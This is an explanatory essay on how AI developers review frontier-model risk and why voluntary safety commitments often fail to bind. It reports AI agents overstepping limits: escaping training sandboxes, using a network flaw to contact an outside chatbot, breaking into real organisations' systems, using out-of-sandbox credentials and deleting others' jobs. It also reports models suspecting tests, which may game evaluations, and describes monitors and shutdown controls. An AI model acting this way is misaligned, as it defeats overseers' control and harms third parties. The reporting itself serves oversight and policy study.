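| Google DeepMind: internal councils | The company | Test results and safety cases | Review the safety case before release |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | The full risk report and reviewers' comments | Decide |
| Anthropic: directors and trustees | Shareholders and the Trust; the trustees choose their own successors | The same report, usually after approval | Must approve in one special case |

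Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the directors and the trustees to approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to existing dangers, including those from rival models. This requirement is sensible because the marginal-risk rule is so permissive. In all other cases, the chief executive and the officer approve the report before sharing it with the directors and trustees.

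In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the trustees had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and urges them to request one next time.

### From training to release

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers assess the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes each stage in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

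Reviewers cannot test a model before it is trained, so when OpenAI prepares to train a successor to its best model, they concentrate on containing it. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm at this stage. It therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors everything frontier models produce. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts the security team and stops the job.

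Staff can also stop a job through a central system called the Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This works even if the researcher who wrote the program gave it no way to stop, and the output also stops if the Control Room itself fails. OpenAI wants this cut-off because its research sometimes involves very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and nobody can check each of their actions by hand.

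In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

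Once OpenAI's staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing systems. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before allowing this access, reviewers test whether the model evades security restrictions and whether its written reasoning would reveal misbehaviour. They also replay past coding sessions to see how the model would have acted. OpenAI adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and continues to monitor everything the model does. At this stage, OpenAI looks especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

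Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, looks again at the alerts raised while staff were using the model, and publishes the main results in a document called a system card. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. After release, investigators look for customers who are trying to build weapons, attack networks or copy the model. They can connect evidence from several accounts, unlike a classifier that processes a single conversation.

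Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind tests its models periodically and sets an alert level below each capability threshold, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. The company's safety cases originally covered public releases, but the 2025 version extended them to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic reviews risk on a regular schedule as well as at each release. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. Under this version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. If it releases a more capable model between reports, it only has to publish a discussion of how the model changes the last report's analysis. For an internal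 model that poses significantly greater risks, it must publish this discussion within 30 days of deciding that the model poses them.

Anthropic's staff may be using a powerful model before outsiders know it exists, whereas a hospital board has to approve a trial before anyone takes the drug. Mowshowitz, for example, learned from the August report about "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use and which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its most capable release at the time. But periodic reports can reveal risks that build up gradually over several releases.

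### Who writes the risk estimate

Anthropic's own specialists write the risk report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. In a trial run of this process in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions by themselves as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR and two named colleagues reviewed the work. For Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

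The August argument about misalignment is close to a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not do much harm without signs of it appearing in their written reasoning or actions. It then divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear in most situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. For each, it asks how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause and how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent. The answers suggested that the risk was very low, but Anthropic settled on "low" to allow for uncertainty.

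Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many of the other claims fail too. It also disclosed mistakes that make the claim harder to check. A model's written reasoning is less informative if training has rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks good. Anthropic had tried to prevent this, but found that the reasoning had leaked into the scoring in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In another case, an employee's unmonitored agent started more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered them only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

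Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, of the misalignment assessment. Like Mowshowitz, Claude warns that a company which knows how it will measure alignment may end up with models that do well on the measure without being any safer. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but Claude is an odd choice of independent reviewer for a report on whether Claude can be trusted.

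Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a well-resourced group would try to develop a biological weapon far worse than past ones. Each attempt would have a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful group would have a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon or releasing it by accident. Multiplying these figures gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that Mowshowitz quotes from the report, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which is what ten such groups would produce.

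Anthropic rates the biological risk as low but not negligible, a label much less informative than its numbers. The top of its range is alarming, at one in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, so the expected loss would be at least that from a 2% yearly chance of another Covid. The company estimates that even a 1% chance could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Some of the danger would exist without AI, and the true figure may be much nearer the bottom of the range. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic's figures are too low, especially for accidental release.

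### Where the benefits come in

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks. In a section of the August report on the benefits of being a frontier company, Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test.

The benefits in that section are mostly Anthropic's own actions rather than the cures and economic growth that appear in arguments for AGI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic lists its delay of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for safety laws, its alignment research and its publication of information about risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the reason. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company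 shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He believes this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

This claim about marginal benefit could be true, but to test it, a reviewer would need to know how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic. The August report concedes that the company speeds up AI development elsewhere, because competitors copy its models, learn from its research and attract investment by pointing to its success. A hospital board reviewing a drug would not count the manufacturer's good example as a benefit of the drug. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the claimed benefits but notes that Anthropic "obviously" cannot be objective about them.

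Google's AI principles, as revised in 2025, still call for development where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. This test covers only risk, though the benefits can influence what counts as sufficient.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a company can weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company announced the delay on 28 September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful to customers, but it also kept OpenAI's agents working on impossible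 tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. Because the benefit and the risk came from the same trait, OpenAI had to assess them together.

### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

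The split lets reviewers reach different decisions for different users. A laboratory developing a vaccine needs detailed answers about viruses, the answers Anthropic least wants to give an anonymous customer. If the company had to treat both the same, it would either deny the laboratory a useful tool or give one to a potential attacker. The board in the blood-pressure trial similarly approved the drug but excluded patients with kidney disease.

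People outside the approved organisations are still at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz describes the biological classifiers on the previous generation as "draconian" and reports relatively low adoption of Fable 5. A student or a small laboratory with a legitimate question may get no answer, and no count of harms will include this.

The arrangement also depends on Anthropic keeping the two groups apart, which it has had trouble doing. According to the August report, a few contractors found a way to get unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. In a much larger failure, Anthropic didn't apply its biological classifiers to traffic from outside firms that rate its models' answers, because the traffic carried a label for internal use. This went on for almost a year and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the contractors' conversation logs and thinks the risk from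 them was low. Its main worry about the mislabelled traffic is that there may be similar mistakes it hasn't found.

Restricting who can use a model does little about misalignment, since a model with unintended goals might act on them while working for an approved customer or inside Anthropic. The company rated that risk as low for Mythos 5.2. Some of the evidence appears in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

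That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

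### OpenAI's September pause

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a task that involved searching for information. It found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

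OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. It looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of the network, so that a single mistake could no longer let an agent out. During the pause, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

The review worked much better in September than in June, when staff on call let the evaluation continue after an alert. This time, OpenAI halted its most important work for 11 days over what seems to have been a fairly harmless question to a chatbot. Two and a half hours was still a long time for the job to keep running. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after Hugging Face covered this alert, staff should have stopped the job much sooner. The 35-second cut-off would help if someone gives the order.

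The pause is good evidence that a leading company will accept some delay for safety. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a problem took a year to fix, or if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI itself decided what justified a pause, what it had to repair and when it had repaired enough. Its promise to wait until it was confident set no standard an outsider could check.

### What outside reviewers add

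METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. It published both versions of the review and explained the differences so readers could see how its assessment had changed.

Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is more critical. It assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's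 methods would have detected a higher risk.

If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it will rise as they improve. Good safeguards might keep working for several generations of models. A company whose models are both limited and well safeguarded still needs to know which of the two is keeping the risk low. Otherwise, it could release a more capable model believing that its safeguards had already been shown to work.

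Jurkovic and colleagues could also read material that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Some of these examples, which outside readers could not see, led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR published a second review, this time of the August section on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. It had much more access than for the first review, including extensive internal company data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

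The disagreement matters because Anthropic usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model could double the pace of AI progress and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. These judgments are getting harder to make. In February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, it admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

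Preparing for outside review can also help a company find facts it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth case in August after collecting transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

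These reviews depend on what the company allows. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could not have known when they began that it would turn out this way. For the November review, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the removals affected its findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a company that expected bad results could have declined.

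Reviewers also need to be free to reach conclusions the company won't like. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and warns against teams whose income depends entirely on continued work with AI companies. These are good rules, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, and few organisations have the necessary expertise.

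Even a well-informed and independent review may come too late to affect a decision. Under version 3.0 of the policy, outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the directors and trustees, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days and hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in future. METR's October review covered models as of 15 July and came out more than three months after that date. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within three weeks of the review's publication.

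## Why voluntary principles often fail to bind

AI companies wrote most of the rules they use to review their models, and they can change those rules. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no legal penalty. It may still keep its word because its staff believe in the commitment or because keeping it requires little sacrifice. Critics doubt these reasons are enough when a rival is about to release a better model.

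### What medicine has and AI lacks

The best-known version of the criticism is in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), which argued that principles modelled on medical ethics would not work as well in AI because AI lacks four things that support them in medicine.

Mittelstadt began with the aims that doctors and patients share. Both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An engineer at an AI company owes no such duty to the people who use the product or to others it affects. Mittelstadt concluded that users cannot trust developers to act in users' interests when principles leave room for interpretation. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues more bluntly that market demand sets the AI industry's goals.

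Medicine also has centuries of debate over hard cases, so a new doctor learns what "do no harm" has meant in practice. Hospitals have tested ways to apply principles, such as consent procedures and ethics committees. A developer told to make an algorithm fair, by contrast, has to choose between several mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which usually cannot hold at the same time.

The last difference is accountability. A doctor who harms patients through misconduct can be sued and lose the licence to practise, whereas software developers don't need a licence. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* asks how anyone could turn principles into rules for AI without knowing who the rules would apply to.

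The history of medicine suggests that accountability matters most of the four. The Nuremberg Code had required consent from research subjects since 1947, and the World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The doctors running the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with a shared aim and well-known principles, yet the study continued until 1972. Review boards gained real power over such studies only when the government made its research funding depend on their approval.

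The AI field has made some progress since 2019 in putting principles into practice through evaluations and safety frameworks, though these methods are far from proven. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, which might require formally establishing AI development as a profession with a standing like that of other high-risk professions. He also wanted to place ethical duties on organisations as well as individuals.

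### Ethics washing

Some critics think that companies like principles because nobody can enforce them. They call this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment instead of polluting less.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and asked how far developers followed them. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of the documents and accountability in 77%, according to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Only one document explained how to apply the principles technically, and its notes were few and limited. Hagendorff argued that AI ethics has no means of enforcing its demands. He also thought that companies' guidelines could persuade legislators that the industry can govern itself and needs no new laws.

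The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, made the accusation that April in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, while industry had many representatives. Metzinger and a colleague had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns".

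It is hard to prove that a company adopted a principle in bad faith, but easier to see what it does when the principle becomes expensive. In 2018, for example, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A few months later it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead.

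Google seems to have given up a chance at a very large contract partly because of its promise. But the promise lasted less than seven years, and Google could end it without anyone's permission. "Ethics washing" is a poor description of a company that makes a promise sincerely and drops it when circumstances change, but people who relied on the promise end up in much the same position as if it had been insincere.

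The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 of the opposite error, which she called "ethics bashing". Some critics had become so suspicious of corporate ethics that they dismissed moral argument about technology altogether. Legislators still need ethical reasoning to decide which harms to forbid and why.

### Does reading a code of ethics change anything?

Principles could also work by changing how individual developers think. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The ACM, a large professional society for computing, updated its code that year.

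The experiment involved 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each read 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas in software work and chose what to do. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their decisions with those of a control group. They observed no effect of the code.

The experiment is good evidence that publishing a code does not change decisions by itself. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, so participants did not risk losing a bonus or missing a deadline by choosing the ethical answer, and with 168 people the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also did not test a code backed by years of training, colleagues who take it seriously and a manager who enforces it, the combination that Mittelstadt thinks makes principles work in medicine.

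### Two firms and a promise

Even developers who fully accept a principle may work for a company that would lose too many customers by following it. Suppose two firms are building AGI and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are fast, accidents are more common and each gets 2. If only one is fast, it wins most of the customers and gets 4, while the careful firm gets 1.

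| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Firm A always gains 1 by going fast. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so each firm still gains by breaking its promise.

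A penalty greater than 1 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast firm gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while a careful firm gets 3 and 1. Care is now better whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to trust the other. If inspectors catch only one breach in five, however, a firm pays a fifth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 5. A firm that would gain $1 billion by cutting corners would have to face a penalty of more than $5 billion.

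Losing customers or key researchers over a broken promise can deter a firm just as a court penalty would, provided the loss exceeds 1. The firms might also discipline each other if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other breaks its promise, then goes fast in every later round. A firm that breaks its promise gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it can expect no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one half.

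This is the best theoretical case for voluntary promises, but it depends on two assumptions that may fail for AGI. The first is that firms will notice each other's breaches, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. The second is that firms expect the competition to continue. A firm that believes the first AGI will settle the contest permanently has no later rounds to worry about.

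The table's payoffs may also be wrong, because they assume that a fast firm does not bear most of the damage from its own accidents. If an accident could ruin the firm that caused it, going fast might be worth less than 3 even against a careful rival, and the firm would be careful out of self-interest. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 suggests that companies are sometimes careful for this reason, at least when the delay is short.

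*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013, models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

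If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of n teams with enmity e chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ = 1 and complete enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams each choose one fifth, which gives 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

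When the teams can see each other's abilities and enmity is complete, the leader cuts its precautions until its level of safety equals its lead, which is just enough to prevent anyone from overtaking it. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is about 67%, up from 50% when abilities are hidden. Publishing how capable each company's models are could therefore make a race more dangerous. Disclosing precautions may help, though, because promises to be careful are hard to sustain if nobody can check them.

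Both models imply the same advice about penalties, but the race model also implies that other changes would help. Having fewer competitors, or competitors who could accept a rival's success, would make the outcome safer even without a fine. OpenAI tried to reduce enmity in this sense when it promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI.

### What happened in the chemical industry

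The chemical industry's attempt at self-regulation is one of the most studied. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade, American chemical manufacturers, worried about their reputation and new laws, started a programme called Responsible Care. Members of their trade association had to adopt principles and codes covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The programme relied on peer pressure and shared advice to make them comply.

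In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in plant size and type of work. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

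King and Lenox could not run an experiment, so the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Their study also measured pollution, whereas Responsible Care was partly about preventing accidents. But their result fits the two-firm example. A heavily polluting company gained the most from a label that made the whole industry look responsible, and it lost nothing by failing to meet the label's standards. In a later comparison of four industry programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found evidence that a credible threat of expulsion can keep such companies from joining just to look responsible.

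### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Campaigners gave the commitments a lukewarm welcome. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called them "only a first step" and asked for enforceable requirements, Common Dreams reported.

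*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One question was whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

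The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, took the first six places. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had themselves published by 31 December 2024, which may differ from what the companies did. Seven of the eight commitments did not require a company to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights, because a detailed description could help a thief. The 17% therefore probably understates actual security, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, and some of the companies mostly used other firms' models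 and had few weights of their own to protect.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. OpenAI already tested its models for weaknesses before it promised to do so, and the leading developers may have scored well because they had the largest safety teams. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know what each company would have done without it.

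The commitments were also worded too narrowly in some places and too vaguely in others. The first version applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could argue that it didn't cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. Some commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to develop their own criteria for whether a company had met them. They recommend promises that specify a goal and the evidence that would show it had been reached, followed by a public report after about six months. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, which is a larger failing than any single low score because it made it hard to tell whether a company had done everything it promised or nothing at all.

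### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. The promise would apply even if every competitor continued training.

Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was similar to the reasoning in the two-firm example. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its place at the frontier and much of its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. The company also pointed out that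 tests of dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results and that governments had been slow to act.

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separately listed what it thought the whole industry should do. This position is coherent for a company that would be careful if others were. By September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most prominent person calling on AI developers to slow down together.

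Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was further evidence that society is poorly prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that if no clear threshold triggers a pause, danger could increase gradually without anyone ever sounding the alarm.

Some critics went much further, and on 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published an open statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted over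 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market flotation the day after the statement was published.

Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would have done little for the world's safety. But its critics are right about the harm done by dropping its promise to pause. Such a promise is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing hurts the company, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had ever had to stop training. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, but it still made promises to stop harder to believe, including those of other companies.

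### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made commitments in 2023, did not sign. Over the preceding summer, AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other people's computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

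webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of "controls and audits" that the accord asks of each company. First, the company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems found.

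The accord contained no dates. In December, the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

| Layer | Deadline | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are |
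| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Who is on it |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Which auditor to hire and when the audit must finish |
| Committee of directors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What to do about bad findings |

With these dates, outsiders can at least see in February whether a company has hired an auditor. They may not learn what the auditor found, because under the accord the reports go to the company's directors. Some companies will also have little to change. OpenAI already has a safety committee of directors, and Anthropic has had METR review several of its risk reports.

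Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts against companies that mislead the public. Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

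The political scientist Mark Bovens considers an organisation accountable if somebody can see what it does, can make it explain itself to a competent body, and can impose consequences. Rost (2026) applies this test and others to six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, though the assessments are one analyst's judgments. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices well because the agency sees the evidence before a product goes on sale and can withdraw its authorisation afterwards. Rost considers voluntary commitments by AI developers the weakest of the six, but includes them because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

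By Bovens's test, the accord does more than the 2023 commitments. An outside auditor will inspect each company, and executives will have to explain their conduct to a committee. But only the company's own directors can impose consequences, and its shareholders want it to keep up with its rivals. In the two-firm example, the accord makes breaches easier to detect but adds no fine for them.

Two Washington think tanks published contrasting assessments that October. Writing for Brookings, Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) describes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves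 other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

They disagree mainly about whether the government needs to back the standard. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged G7 leaders to take up AI executives' proposal for common standards, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

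Wheeler has the stronger argument on the accord as it stands, because a company that chooses its own standards and auditor can pick lenient ones. Londoño's reading would gain support if one of the six companies delayed an important model because of an auditor's findings, especially if a competitor was about to release its own.

### What voluntary principles can do

Defenders of voluntary principles argue that such principles are quick to adopt, set expectations, expose companies to blame and give legislators a draft to work from. They rarely claim that the principles bind companies as a law would.

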